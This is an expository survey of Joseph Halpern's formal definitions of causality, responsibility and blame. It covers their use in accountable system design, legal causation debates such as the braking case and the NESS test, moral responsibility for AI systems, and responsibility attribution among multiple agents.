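# How Joseph Halpern's work on causality and responsibility has shaped research on AI accountability

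## The definitions of cause, responsibility and blame

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell University, defined mathematically what it means for one event to cause another and how much responsibility or blame an agent bears for an outcome. He developed the definition of cause with Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, and the measures of responsibility and blame with Hana Chockler, then at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. Halpern taught at Cornell from 1996 until his death in February 2026, aged 72, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *A Renaissance Man* (2026). Researchers on AI accountability have used the definitions to design systems, analyze legal causation, divide responsibility among several agents and explain what classifiers do.

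The definitions concern actual causes, which are events that brought about a particular outcome in a particular case. "David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer" is a claim about an actual cause, and it could be false even though the general claim that smoking causes lung cancer is true.

### Structural causal models

The definitions of cause, responsibility and blame all use a structural causal model, which consists of variables and equations that determine each variable's value from the values of others. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) illustrates this with a forest fire. Let L be 1 if lightning strikes, MD be 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and FF be 1 if the forest burns, with each being 0 otherwise. If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both the lightning and the match, the equation is FF = min(L, MD), the smaller of the two values.

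The weather and the arsonist's state of mind lie outside the model. Their values make up the context, from which the equations determine the values of all the other variables. Here the context makes L and MD both 1, so FF is 1 and the forest burns.

To work out what would have happened if the arsonist had not dropped the match, the modeller performs an intervention, replacing the equation for MD with MD = 0 and recomputing. L is still 1, FF becomes min(1, 0) = 0, and there is no fire. The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program and runs in one direction only, so setting FF to 0 by some outside means, such as a fire crew, leaves the lightning and the match unchanged.

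*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl 2000, revised until 2005) defines the causes of a particular event using a model that already contains causal knowledge. Halpern and Pearl argue that this isn't circular because the model contains only general knowledge, such as the fact that lightning can start fires. What counts as a cause of the particular event depends on the chosen model.

### Where the but-for test fails

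A but-for cause is an event without which the outcome would not have happened. In the wet forest, the match and the lightning are both but-for causes of the fire. Lawyers routinely use the but-for test, and it works in simple cases.

Overdetermination occurs when either of two events would have been enough to cause an outcome. For example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown, so on the but-for test neither throw caused it to shatter.

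In the better-known version, Suzy's rock arrives first. Billy aimed just as well, but his rock arrives after the bottle has shattered. This case, called preemption, is a more serious problem for the test because nobody doubts that Suzy broke the bottle, yet it would have shattered even without her throw.

A model with variables only for the two throws (ST and BT) and the shattering (BS) represents these stories identically. Halpern and Pearl therefore added SH, for "Suzy's rock hits", and BH, for "Billy's rock hits the intact bottle". SH is 1 if Suzy throws. BH is 1 if Billy throws and SH is 0. The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

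### The three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition

The simplest version is the latest, from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. An event, or a combination of events, is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1.** The event and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2.** There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if we hold them at the values they actually had and change the event, the outcome does not happen.
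- **AC3.** The event is minimal: no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions. (Otherwise "Suzy threw and sneezed" would be a cause of the shattering.)

AC2 does nearly all the work. It is the but-for test with permission to freeze parts of the actual situation, and the frozen values are the contingency. For the preemption case the model gives these values:

| | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
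| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw, BH held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second row is the failed but-for test. In the third row we keep Billy's rock from hitting, as in the actual case, and the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw passes AC2. We can't do the same for Billy's throw, because that would mean holding SH at 0 when its actual value was 1. Whatever we freeze at its actual value, Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

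When both rocks hit the bottle at the same time, changing only one throw does not save it, whichever other variables are held at their actual values. Changing both throws does, so the cause is the pair, and each throw is only "part of a cause". Halpern remarked that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause in this sense.

The earlier versions, from 2001 and 2005, have a looser AC2. The contingency may include values that never occurred, such as Billy not throwing. Each of two simultaneous throws then counts as a cause on its own. This change alone would also make Billy's throw a cause in the preemption case, so both versions add a second check. With the suspected cause in place, the outcome must still occur under the contingency, even if we return other variables to their actual values.

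Mark Hopkins and Pearl showed that the 2001 check was too weak, using the example of a prisoner who dies if either B or C shoots him. B's gun works only if A has loaded it, while C loads his own. In fact, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C does. If B had shot and C had not, A's loading would have decided whether the prisoner lived, so the 2001 version counts it as a cause of death even though B never fired. The 2005 version requires the outcome to persist even when only some of these changes are made. If C does not shoot and B still does not, the prisoner lives, so A's loading is no longer counted as a cause.

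The 2005 version still gave odd results in some cases. If candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, B's voters are not causes of A's victory under that version. They become causes if a third candidate is added who gets no votes, because one can imagine eight of A's supporters defecting to the third candidate. A would then lead that candidate by only 9 votes to 8, and one of B's voters could create a tie by voting for the third candidate instead. The modified version excludes such imagined defections.

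All three versions agree about but-for causes, and anything that is part of a cause under the modified version is a cause under both earlier ones. They can disagree about other cases, which matters because later users picked different versions. Halpern knew of no convincing way to show that any definition was the "right" one, and thought the best anyone could do was to show that a definition was useful.

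### Degree of responsibility

Cause is an all-or-nothing concept. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) points out that this loses a distinction people care about. Someone who votes for the winner in an 11–0 election seems less responsible for the result than someone who does so in a 6–5 election.

Chockler and Halpern define an event's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on the event. An event that is not a cause gets 0. In a 6–5 vote, any winning voter could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. In an 11–0 vote, five others must first switch sides to bring the count to 6–5, so k is 5 and each voter gets 1/6. In a 1001–0 vote, each voter gets 1/501. In the preemption case, Suzy gets 1/2 because one change (Billy not throwing) is needed to make the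 outcome depend on her throw, and Billy gets 0.

The degree of responsibility measures how close an event came to being decisive. It does not divide a fixed quantity of responsibility among the people involved, so the degrees need not add up to 1. In the 6–5 vote, the degrees of the six winning voters add up to 6, and in the 11–0 vote, the degrees of all eleven add up to 11/6. Suzy is the only cause of the broken bottle and has a degree of 1/2, so the total in that case is 1/2.

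The modified definition does not allow imagined changes to other variables, so the formula needs adjusting. In *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017) divide 1 by the sum of the sizes of the cause and the contingency, choosing the pair that makes this sum smallest. At 6–5, a single vote is a cause with nothing frozen, so it has a responsibility of 1. At 11–0, six votes together make a cause, so each has 1/6. Suzy's throw is a cause of size one with one variable frozen, so she again has 1/2.

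The two formulas do not always match. In an example from Halpern's 2015 paper, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If 80 kilograms is enough to kill them, the modified definition counts only A as a cause, since A's waste was sufficient whatever B did, and B's degree of responsibility is 0. The earlier versions also count B as a cause if A could have dumped 50 kilograms instead, because B's waste would then have made the difference. That one imagined change gives B a degree of 1/2. Halpern observed that the legal system would typically want to treat B as a contributor, but doubted whether that should depend on how much A was able to dump.

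### Degree of blame

Responsibility in this sense does not depend on what anyone knew. A doctor whose drug kills a patient may have a degree of responsibility of 1 but deserve no blame if he had no idea the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure.

Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility. It is the sum, over the situations the agent considered possible before acting, of the degree of responsibility in each situation multiplied by the probability the agent gave it. In their example, a firing squad of ten marksmen shoots a prisoner, who dies. One marksman has live bullets and the rest have blanks, but none of them knows who has the live bullets. The marksman with live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10.

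Chockler and Halpern noted that a court may care less about what the doctor believed than about what he should have believed, and degree of blame can be calculated from the probabilities he should have assigned. The definition can also assign blame to company B. If B had thought there was a 30 per cent chance that A would dump only 50 kilograms, and otherwise expected A to dump 100, B's degree of blame would be 0.3 even though its waste turned out not to be a cause.

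### Normality and blameworthiness

All three versions still give the wrong verdict in some cases. Suppose Bodyguard puts an antidote in Victim's coffee. Assassin then adds poison, which he would not have done without the antidote (perhaps he only wants to make Bodyguard look good). Victim drinks the coffee and survives. If the poison is held fixed and the antidote is removed, Victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of the survival. Most people would disagree, since the antidote only cancelled a danger that it had brought about.

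In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) had already concluded that there must be more to causality than structural equations, and he added a ranking of situations by how normal they are. In the version he later developed with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, a contingency counts only if the situation it produces is at least as normal as what actually happened. Assassin would be acting out of character if he poisoned the coffee without the antidote, so that situation is less normal than the actual one. It is therefore excluded, and the antidote is no longer a cause.

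Modellers need to choose the ranking carefully. Under the modified definition, Suzy's throw is a cause only because of a situation in which Billy, whose aim is perfect, throws at an intact bottle and misses. Chockler and Halpern had already noted that a modeller might want to forbid that combination, but if the modeller ranks it too low, Suzy's throw is no longer a cause either.

Chockler and Halpern also left out intentions and alternatives, deliberately. Truman was in part responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, they wrote, but whether he acted wrongly depends on what else he could have done. Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, written with the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner, brought the alternatives in. Their degree of blameworthiness compares the chosen act with each alternative in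 turn:

(how much more likely the act made the outcome) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

If either difference is negative, it counts as 0. The agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest score over all the alternatives. The modeller chooses N, which must be larger than any of the costs, and a larger N means that cost reduces blameworthiness less.

If an agent does not pull a lever, six people die. If he pulls it, five still die and the sixth dies with probability 0.2. Assuming that pulling the lever has no cost, his blameworthiness for doing nothing is 0 for the five deaths and 0.8 for the sixth. Cost matters in another case, where Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's inaction raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but the cost of saving him was so high that, with N close to that cost, Bob's blameworthiness is close to 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner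 conceded that how much cost reduces blameworthiness is somewhat subjective. They treated blameworthiness as one component of moral responsibility, alongside actual cause and intention, which they defined separately.

### Causes without causal models

Near the end of his life, Halpern made the definition less dependent on structural models. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, restate it roughly as follows. A is a cause of B if, first, A and B are both true; second, there is another true statement C such that B would have been false if A had been false and C had stayed true; and third, A is minimal. C serves the same purpose as the frozen variables. The restatement applies in any framework that gives meaning to statements of the form "if X had been true, Y would have been true", including the closest-possible-worlds accounts that philosophers have used since the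 1970s. Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, also build a theory of counterfactuals that does not start from interventions, but it concerns probabilities across worlds.

The older definition required a cause to be a list of variables with their values. The newer one also allows a cause to be a disjunction ("one of the two valves was open") or a negation, and both causes and outcomes can involve beliefs or counterfactuals nested inside one another. For example, one can ask whether Alice took a vaccine because she believed it was effective.

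The restatement also permits backtracking, where supposing a different event means supposing a different history behind it. An intervention, by contrast, leaves everything upstream unchanged. If the closest world in which Billy does not throw is one in which neither child throws, then backtracking makes Billy's throw a cause of the shattering. Including the original context in C rules out backtracking, so Billy's throw is again not a cause.

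So much now depends on which statements may serve as C. Halpern and Pass prove that, with suitable limits on C, the new definition agrees with the old one. Without limits the definition fails, because C could be "A happened or B did not". This is true whenever A happened, and if it is kept true when A is removed, B must disappear too, whatever A and B are. Limits that are too tight also change the verdicts. Suppose Bob is in a room with a ticking bomb that a secret 100-digit code would defuse, and he runs away. Under the older definition, his running is a cause of the explosion because he could have entered the right code. If C may contain no disjunctions or negations, his running is a cause only if he would actually have entered the right code had he stayed, which seems more sensible. But Halpern and Pass add that if the code had only one digit, the older verdict would arguably be better.

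## Causal models in accountable system design and in law

*Actual Causality*, Halpern's 2016 book on the definitions, ends with a chapter on applications that covers accountability before databases and program verification. Unglue.it, a catalogue of free e-books, describes the book's goal as a definition that could help a jury decide a case or a programmer find the line of code that made software fail.

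Computer security researchers had begun a year earlier. In *Program Actions as Actual Causes*, Datta, Garg and colleagues (2015) studied protocols for tasks such as authentication and electronic voting, which are secure as long as every participant runs the prescribed program. If several participants deviate and security fails, some of the deviations may not have contributed to the failure. Datta and colleagues wanted to identify the deviations that caused the failure before holding anyone accountable.

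### Accountability as a pattern in a graph

*Designing Accountable Systems* (2021), which Kacianka wrote with Alexander Pretschner at the Technical University of Munich, credited Datta and colleagues, and Chockler and Halpern, with proposing actual causality as a building block for accountability. Kacianka and Pretschner wanted to use it earlier, while engineers are still designing a system.

They treat causation as necessary for accountability but not sufficient. A worn cable can cause a crash, for example, but it cannot answer for it. They use the Halpern–Pearl definition of a cause, with no social meaning attached. Someone is responsible for an outcome if it would not have happened had they acted normally, so responsibility depends on a norm, unlike Chockler and Halpern's numerical degree of responsibility. Accountability also requires a person or company (the agent) that must answer to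 someone else (the principal).

The requirement that the agent be a person or company was new. *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models* (Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner, 2020) had treated a self-driving car as the agent and its video and log data as its account. The later paper excludes technical components as agents, so accountability cannot be passed to the machine.

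Social scientists disagree about what accountability is. Kacianka and Pretschner did not pick a winner, but translated several definitions into patterns of arrows in a causal graph:

- **Lindberg.** The agent must explain its conduct to the principal, who may punish a failure to explain. An arrow runs from the agent's action to the effect, often through a mediator such as power steering. Further arrows run to the principal, who observes but does not intervene.
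- **Bovens.** The graph is the same, but the agent reports regularly instead of on demand.
- **Hall.** The agent only has to believe that someone may evaluate its conduct. The arrow to the principal need not exist in reality.
- **RACI.** This management chart lists who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. Its pattern adds a person who instructs the agent and a variable for the outcome of consultations.

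A designer then follows four steps:

1. Identify the event for which someone should be accountable.
2. Identify the possible agents.
3. Choose a definition of accountability.
4. Check whether the model of the system contains the pattern for those agents, and change the model if it does not.

The graph also helps engineers decide what to log. If a variable cannot affect the event, they can justify not recording it, which saves storage and may protect privacy. Kacianka and Pretschner drew the steps from their experience and said that better ones probably exist.

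### The Uber crash

In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dimly lit road in Arizona. Uber's software had repeatedly misclassified her, and the safety driver was not watching the road. Volvo, which built the chassis, argued that its collision-avoidance system would have prevented the crash if Uber had not turned it off.

Kacianka and Pretschner's model has three possible agents: Uber (U), Volvo (V) and the driver (D). Each variable is either true or false. V means that Volvo's emergency brake is enabled, and D that the driver tries to avoid the pedestrian. S and E mean that the software and the emergency brake try to do so. T means that the car takes evasive action, and P that it hits the pedestrian. If the driver can take over at any time, the equations are:

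- S = U
- E = V and not U (Uber's involvement disables Volvo's brake)
- T = S or E or D
- P = not T

In a second design the driver's input goes through the software, so S = U or D, and T = S or E. A third design shuts the driver out: S = U, and T = S or E. The first and third designs give these results:

| | Driver can take over | Driver shut out |
|---|---|---|
| All three inactive | Crash | Crash |
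| Only Uber acts | No crash | No crash |
| Only Volvo's brake is enabled | No crash | No crash |
| Only the driver acts | No crash | Crash |

In the first design, when all three are inactive, changing any one of them averts the crash, so each is a but-for cause. In the third design, the driver's variable D appears in no equation that leads to the crash, so the driver is not a cause and cannot be accountable.

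Applying the four steps, Kacianka and Pretschner rejected RACI because the model has no variables for consultation. They preferred Lindberg's definition to Bovens's because crashes are too rare to need regular reports. None of the designs contains a principal, a role they expected the authorities to fill. They found the third design the easiest to make accountable because it leaves the fewest candidates for who is accountable. But they noted that the other two might be attractive in practice, because with a human in the loop, the system can make wrong decisions without the manufacturer being clearly accountable.

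They called the example highly simplified because real systems rarely have only true-or-false variables, and because the model leaves out preemption and reduces whole companies to single variables. They also said that building causal models of systems that include people is still hard, although engineers can derive parts of these models from existing fault trees and attack trees. In *Actual Causality Canvas*, Ibrahim, Klesel and colleagues from the same group also thought the Halpern–Pearl definition would fit such systems well, provided someone used it in concrete applications.

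The simplifications matter more than this suggests. In the model, Uber's involvement both disables Volvo's brake and makes the software avoid the pedestrian, so the model cannot represent Volvo's allegation that Uber turned off the brake and its software then failed to act. A crash is possible only when U and V are both false, and then Volvo is a but-for cause even in the third design. Yet Kacianka and Pretschner ruled Volvo out as an agent, reasoning that Uber overrides it. A separate variable for Uber's decision to turn off the brake would solve the problem. If Volvo's brake was enabled and Uber's decision disabled it, that decision is a but-for cause of the crash and Volvo's conduct is not.

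The example also doesn't require the Halpern–Pearl definition, because the but-for test is enough to answer every question in it. The definition becomes useful when two failures occur and either alone would have caused the harm.

### The braking case

Philosophers and legal theorists have argued for decades about a case inspired by a 1928 Alabama lawsuit. A rental company failed to repair a car's brakes. The driver, who did not know about the defect, hit a pedestrian without trying to brake. The pedestrian would have escaped injury only if the company had repaired the brakes and the driver had used them.

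The philosopher Enno Fischer, in *Broken Brakes and Dreaming Drivers*, modelled the case with four variables. RB is 1 if the company repairs the brakes, AB is 1 if the driver applies them, BO is 1 if the brakes operate, and PH is 1 if the car hits the pedestrian. The equations are BO = min(RB, AB) and PH = 1 − BO. In the actual case, the company did not repair the brakes and the driver did not apply them, so RB and AB were both 0.

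Neither failure is a cause under the but-for test, because the accident would still have happened if only one had been corrected. Both are causes under the 2005 Halpern–Pearl definition, because the accident would have depended on the driver's failure to brake if the company had repaired the brakes, and on the company's failure to repair them if the driver had braked. The modified definition does not allow one failure to be tested by supposing that the other was corrected, so the cause is the pair of failures, and each is part of it.

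Many legal theorists would instead use the NESS test, which Richard Wright developed from earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. The driver's failure to brake, the speed of the car and the absence of any barrier were together sufficient for the injury, and the last two would not have been sufficient on their own. The same reasoning applies to the company's failure, so both failures seem to be causes.

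In the case of a driver who failed to brake in a car with defective brakes, Wright argued in 2011 that only the driver's failure was a cause of the accident. Braking happens in stages. The driver presses the pedal, fluid puts pressure on the cylinders, and the pads slow the wheels. Because the process failed at the first stage, the defect had no effect. Wright compared this to a fielder catching a ball headed for a window while a second fielder stands behind him, ready to catch it. Only the first fielder prevents the damage.

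Fischer objects by replacing the second fielder with a solid brick wall. Wright has to say that the fielder still saved the window, which Fischer finds implausible because the ball could not realistically have got past the wall. Broken brakes are more like the wall than a fielder who might have dropped the ball, since they would not have worked even if the driver had pressed the pedal. In 2022 Wright changed his mind and gave priority to the company because the brakes failed first. Fischer thinks the comparison supports this view no better, since nobody would credit the wall with stopping a ball that the fielder had already caught.

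Fischer also looked for a model that would support Wright's earlier view. In this model, a variable BF is 1 if the brakes "fail", meaning that someone presses the pedal and nothing happens. The pedestrian is hit if the brakes fail or if the driver does not press the pedal. BF was 0 because nobody pressed the pedal. If we hold BF at 0 and have the driver brake, the pedestrian is safe, so under the modified definition the driver's failure is a cause and the company's is not. But the model contains a direct arrow from the driver's inaction to the injury that bypasses the condition of the brakes, and Fischer could find no physical process that matched it.

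### Who chooses the model

In court, each side could propose a model that favours it. If the verdict depends on the model and nothing settles which model is right, the definition does not resolve the dispute. Kacianka and colleagues had already warned engineers that modelling is "highly subjective", but engineers designing a car at least share the goal of making it work.

Halpern saw this dependence as potentially useful. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* he replied that it moves the question "to the right arena", a debate about which model better represents the world, and that people have such debates in legal arguments all the time. Fischer found the reply incomplete because, if lawyers already have these debates informally, they need some other reason to use the formal framework.

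His own answer is that a model shows which assumptions need evidence. Legal inquiry usually starts from a claim, such as that the driver alone caused the injury. In the simple model, the driver and the company play interchangeable roles, so anyone making this claim must find a fact that distinguishes the two. One such fact would be that the driver could have swerved. Adding that option to the model makes the driver's conduct a but-for cause, while repairing the brakes would still have changed nothing. The court then knows to look for evidence of whether the driver could have swerved. If the driver had instead learned of the defect just before the accident and therefore not braked, the model would need an arrow from the company's failure to the driver's.

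The method can also explain why similar cases provoke different reactions. In an example by the legal scholar David A. Fischer, a painter throws a spray can into the trash, and it explodes when the trash is burning. The label warned conspicuously about fumes but not about fire, and the painter had not read it. The structure looks the same as in the braking case, yet most participants in a test put the missing warning first. Enno Fischer suggests that they had a different model in mind, in which a conspicuous warning about explosions might have caught the painter's eye, so the manufacturer's failure helped cause the painter's failure to read the label.

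Enno Fischer admits that common sense could have produced the point about swerving, and that the models' role is largely expository. He expects them to help most in jury trials, where evidence arrives over several days and in no particular order. He cites experiments by Alice Liefgreen and David Lagnado (2023) suggesting that showing jurors causal models of competing explanations can change their decisions, though not necessarily for the better. Using the models this way is much less ambitious than using them to decide who caused the harm, but it does not require everyone to accept the same definition.

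### A counterfactual NESS test

In *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, Beckers (2020) reports that Wright opposes counterfactual analyses of causation and is sceptical of accounts that use structural equations. Beckers argues that a structural equation can express exactly what Wright means by a causal law, a rule by which certain conditions bring about a result and not the reverse. He therefore restated the NESS test with such equations. In his version, an event directly causes an outcome if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that guarantees the outcome whatever values the other variables take, and the set would not guarantee it without that event. Chains of direct causes also count. Halpern had published his own version of the NESS test in 2008, but Beckers found that it could miss even a but-for cause.

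Allowing chains creates a problem. Suppose Billy throws a rock at a bottle and Suzy does not. Because Suzy does not throw, her rock does not hit. Because her rock does not hit and Billy throws, his rock hits and the bottle shatters. Each link passes the test, so Suzy's not throwing counts as a cause of the shattering, which Beckers calls unacceptable.

He added a counterfactual condition: the event must have an alternative that would not have caused the same outcome along the same path or part of it. Under this condition, Suzy's not throwing is no longer a cause. It leads to the shattering through SH (her rock hitting) and BH (Billy's rock hitting), and if she had thrown, the bottle would have shattered through SH, which is part of that path. When she does throw, her throw is still a cause, because it works through SH alone, while not throwing would have worked through BH as well. In Fischer's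 simple model of the braking case, each failure is a cause in its own right under this test.

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) used this test to build a definition of moral responsibility meant for people to apply to AI systems and for the systems to use in their own decisions. To avoid the debate about free will, he assumed that a system controls any action that results from the correct operation of its program. His definition therefore has only two conditions, one about causation and one about what the agent believed.

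Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner never explicitly defined moral responsibility, so Beckers assembled a definition from their work for comparison. It requires that the agent's action was at least part of a cause under the modified definition of causality, and that the agent believed some alternative would have made the outcome less likely. Beckers gave a counterexample to each condition.

The first changes the story of the prisoner and the loaded gun. A loads B's gun and B does not shoot, but now C shoots only because B does not. If A had not loaded the gun and B had pulled the trigger, the prisoner would have lived. Neither change alone would have saved him, so the modified definition counts A's loading as part of a cause. Beckers thinks this is a mistake, because the loading could contribute to the death only if B fired, and B never did. On his test, A's loading is not a cause.

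In the second case, ten marksmen with live bullets execute a prisoner, and each is certain that the others will shoot. No marksman believes that holding fire would make the death less likely, so none of them counts as responsible. This case is more damaging because few people would excuse the entire firing squad, whereas they may disagree about A.

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees had proposed a different condition: an agent is responsible if he failed to minimize the probability of *causing* the outcome. Beckers showed that this fails too. An assassin thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that his partner will turn on a switch that sets off a bomb. If he turns on his own switch, the bomb is certain to explode, but his action will be a cause only if his partner's switch is off, which has a 40 per cent chance. If he leaves his switch off, the bomb is wired so that his inaction will be a cause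 whenever his partner's switch is on, which has a 60 per cent chance. He can therefore minimize his chance of being a cause by guaranteeing the explosion.

Beckers ranks the two considerations. An agent whose action caused the outcome is responsible if, in the agent's view, an alternative would have made the outcome less likely. The agent is also responsible if an alternative would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it. This covers both the assassin and the firing squad. Beckers calculates the degree of responsibility by adding the increase in the probability of the outcome to α times any increase in the probability of causing it. The modeller has to choose α, just as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's modeller has to choose how much cost matters. Beckers supported the definition with invented cases and did not test it on a working AI system.

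### The obedient gang

Another of Beckers's counterexamples comes from *Actual Causality*, a 2018 review of Halpern's book by Ian Rosenberg and Clark Glymour of Carnegie Mellon University. In the example, a gang leader orders a henchman to join him in shooting someone. The henchman shoots if and only if the leader does, and either shot would kill.

Under the modified definition, the leader's shot is a but-for cause, because if he had not fired, neither man would have. The henchman's shot is not part of a cause. The victim would still have died if the henchman alone had not fired, and the pair of shots is not minimal because the leader's shot is already a cause by itself. Rosenberg and Glymour called this result "morally intolerable". The result is the same if the henchman is only likely to obey, and he has no blame under Halpern's definition of degree of blame.

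They thought the same verdict was correct for machines. If one component is stuck and forces a second into the wrong state, a mechanic should replace the first. Halpern told them he accepted the definition's verdict on cases with this structure.

The 2005 definition does make the henchman a cause, because it allows a contingency in which he shoots and the leader does not. The modified definition also gives a different answer if the modeller uses one variable for the leader's order and another for the leader's shot. The order is then a but-for cause, and the henchman's shot is part of a second cause made up of both shots, as when two rocks hit the bottle at once. So the counterexample depends partly on a coarse model, but this does little to solve the problem for a jury, which should not have to find the right variables before it can say that a man who shot someone helped to kill that person.

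Rosenberg and Glymour were harsher about normality. They examined several ways Halpern had tried to add it to the modified definition and concluded that all of them fail on Suzy and Billy, a case the plain definition handles well. They also concluded that using Halpern's theory as a serious guide in law and moral appraisal would be "a very bad thing". Fischer points to a separate obstacle to using normality in law, because theorists such as Wright want factual causation kept free of judgments about what is normal.

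### Use by lawyers

Several researchers have nevertheless applied causal models to legal cases. Fischer's list includes *Causal analysis for attributing responsibility in legal cases* (2015), which Chockler wrote with Norman Fenton, Jeroen Keppens and David Lagnado for a conference on AI and law.

In *Causal AI* (2024), Gerhard Wagner, a tort lawyer and professor at Humboldt University of Berlin, expects causal models to transform how courts deal with causation. But he cites Halpern only for basic distinctions, such as that between general and actual causation, and describes the but-for test as "remarkably persistent" after decades of criticism. He expects the advances in computer science to matter mainly for questions of general causation, such as whether a drug or a chemical causes a disease, where courts have sometimes waited decades for an answer.

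## Dividing responsibility among several agents

The cases so far involve a few events that each happen once. AI agents that work together act many times and react to one another, so changing one action also changes what the others would have done next. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) applies Halpern's definitions to a standard model of such teams.

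In this model, several agents act in rounds, and each sees only part of the situation. An agent's information state is whatever it bases its choice on, such as the cards in its hand. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each information state. The agents' actions and chance determine the next situation.

These probabilities aren't enough to determine what would have happened in a particular run if an agent had acted differently. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore rewrite the process as a structural causal model. Each random step becomes a fixed equation with a noise variable, and the values of these variables make up the context. To test a different action, they substitute it for the original and replay the run with the same noise.

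Several causal models can fit the same observed behaviour but imply different outcomes had an agent acted differently. Suppose a robot drops half its parcels whichever hand it uses. In one model, a parcel that slips from one hand would also have slipped from the other. In another, switching hands would have saved it. Both models predict the same rate of dropped parcels. Triantafyllou and colleagues used a family of models that excludes one kind of implausible counterfactual, and warned that the choice of model can significantly affect claims about causes.

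### The bodyguard and the assassin

In their main example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in either the victim's water or his wine. The antidote works only if it is in the same drink as the poison. An assassin watches and poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, so the assassin poisons the wine and the victim dies.

The assassin's choice is a but-for cause of the death. Under the modified definition, the bodyguard's choice is also a cause, because the victim survives if we keep the poison in the wine and move the antidote there. Triantafyllou and colleagues find this counterintuitive. The bodyguard had no control over the outcome, because the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink lacked the antidote.

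Adding a ranking of situations by normality doesn't help. Given the assassin's aim, a situation in which the poison and the antidote are in the same drink is less normal than what happened. If the ranking excludes it, the assassin's choice is no longer a cause either, and the death has no cause.

The modified definition applies its minimality condition only to the cause. Triantafyllou and colleagues instead require the cause and its contingency to be minimal when taken together, a property they call Actual Cause-Witness Minimality. The bodyguard's choice is a cause only with the assassin's choice as the contingency. But the assassin's choice is a cause with no contingency, so the combination of the two choices is not minimal and the bodyguard's choice no longer counts as a cause.

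Their other property, Counterfactual Eligibility, comes from a different poisoning example. An assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water, and his policy is to do so unless it is already poisoned. He poisons it at the first chance, does nothing at the second, and the victim dies. If he had not poisoned it at the first chance, he would have done so at the second. The but-for cause is therefore the combination of poisoning the water at the first chance and not poisoning it at the second.

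Counterfactual Eligibility removes the odd member of this pair, the assassin's inaction. Under this condition, an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have been in the same information state at that point in the alternative history. At his second chance the assassin saw poisoned water, but in the alternative history he would have seen clean water, so his inaction belongs in the contingency. Triantafyllou and colleagues' own definition starts from a but-for cause and uses this test to divide its actions between the cause and the contingency.

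### How a policy can lower an agent's score

In this setting, an agent's degree of responsibility is the number of its actions in a cause divided by the total number of actions in the cause and the contingency. If there are several causes, the agent's degree of responsibility is the highest of the resulting values.

In the second poisoning, the cause contains one action and the contingency contains another, so the assassin's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If his policy had been to use only the first chance and not try again, the death would have depended on that one action and his degree of responsibility would have been 1.

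Triantafyllou and colleagues change the formula in two ways. They don't count an agent's own actions in the contingency, which gives the assassin a degree of 1 under either policy. They also replace the highest result with a weighted average over all the causes and contingencies, so the score reflects how many causes an agent takes part in. The modeller chooses the weights, and in one game the researchers analyzed, most of the responsibility moved from one player to the other as the weights incorporated more information.

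They tested the definitions on a team version of the card game Goofspiel, in which players bid cards for prizes. Two agents followed simple fixed rules against two opponents, and the researchers examined 250 games that the agents failed to win. In at least half of the games with 12 agent actions, the modified definition included two or more actions that broke Counterfactual Eligibility, and the but-for test included three or more.

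Correcting the violations changed the agents' degrees of responsibility in a single game by a total of at most 50 to 112 per cent, depending on how the degrees were calculated. Enforcing Actual Cause-Witness Minimality changed the Chockler–Halpern degrees in only one of the 250 games, so the bodyguard problem hardly affected the original measure. Violations of Counterfactual Eligibility affected that measure more than they affected any of the alternative measures. The experiment shows how often the definitions disagree, but it can't show which is right, because the new properties determine what counts as a violation.

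The 2022 calculations required the investigator to know the noise and try every combination of actions, which quickly becomes impractical. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) addressed both problems. It adapted Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising branches of a tree of possible actions, to look for causes within a fixed computing budget. If the noise is unknown, the method samples contexts that fit the observed run and averages the resulting degrees of responsibility.

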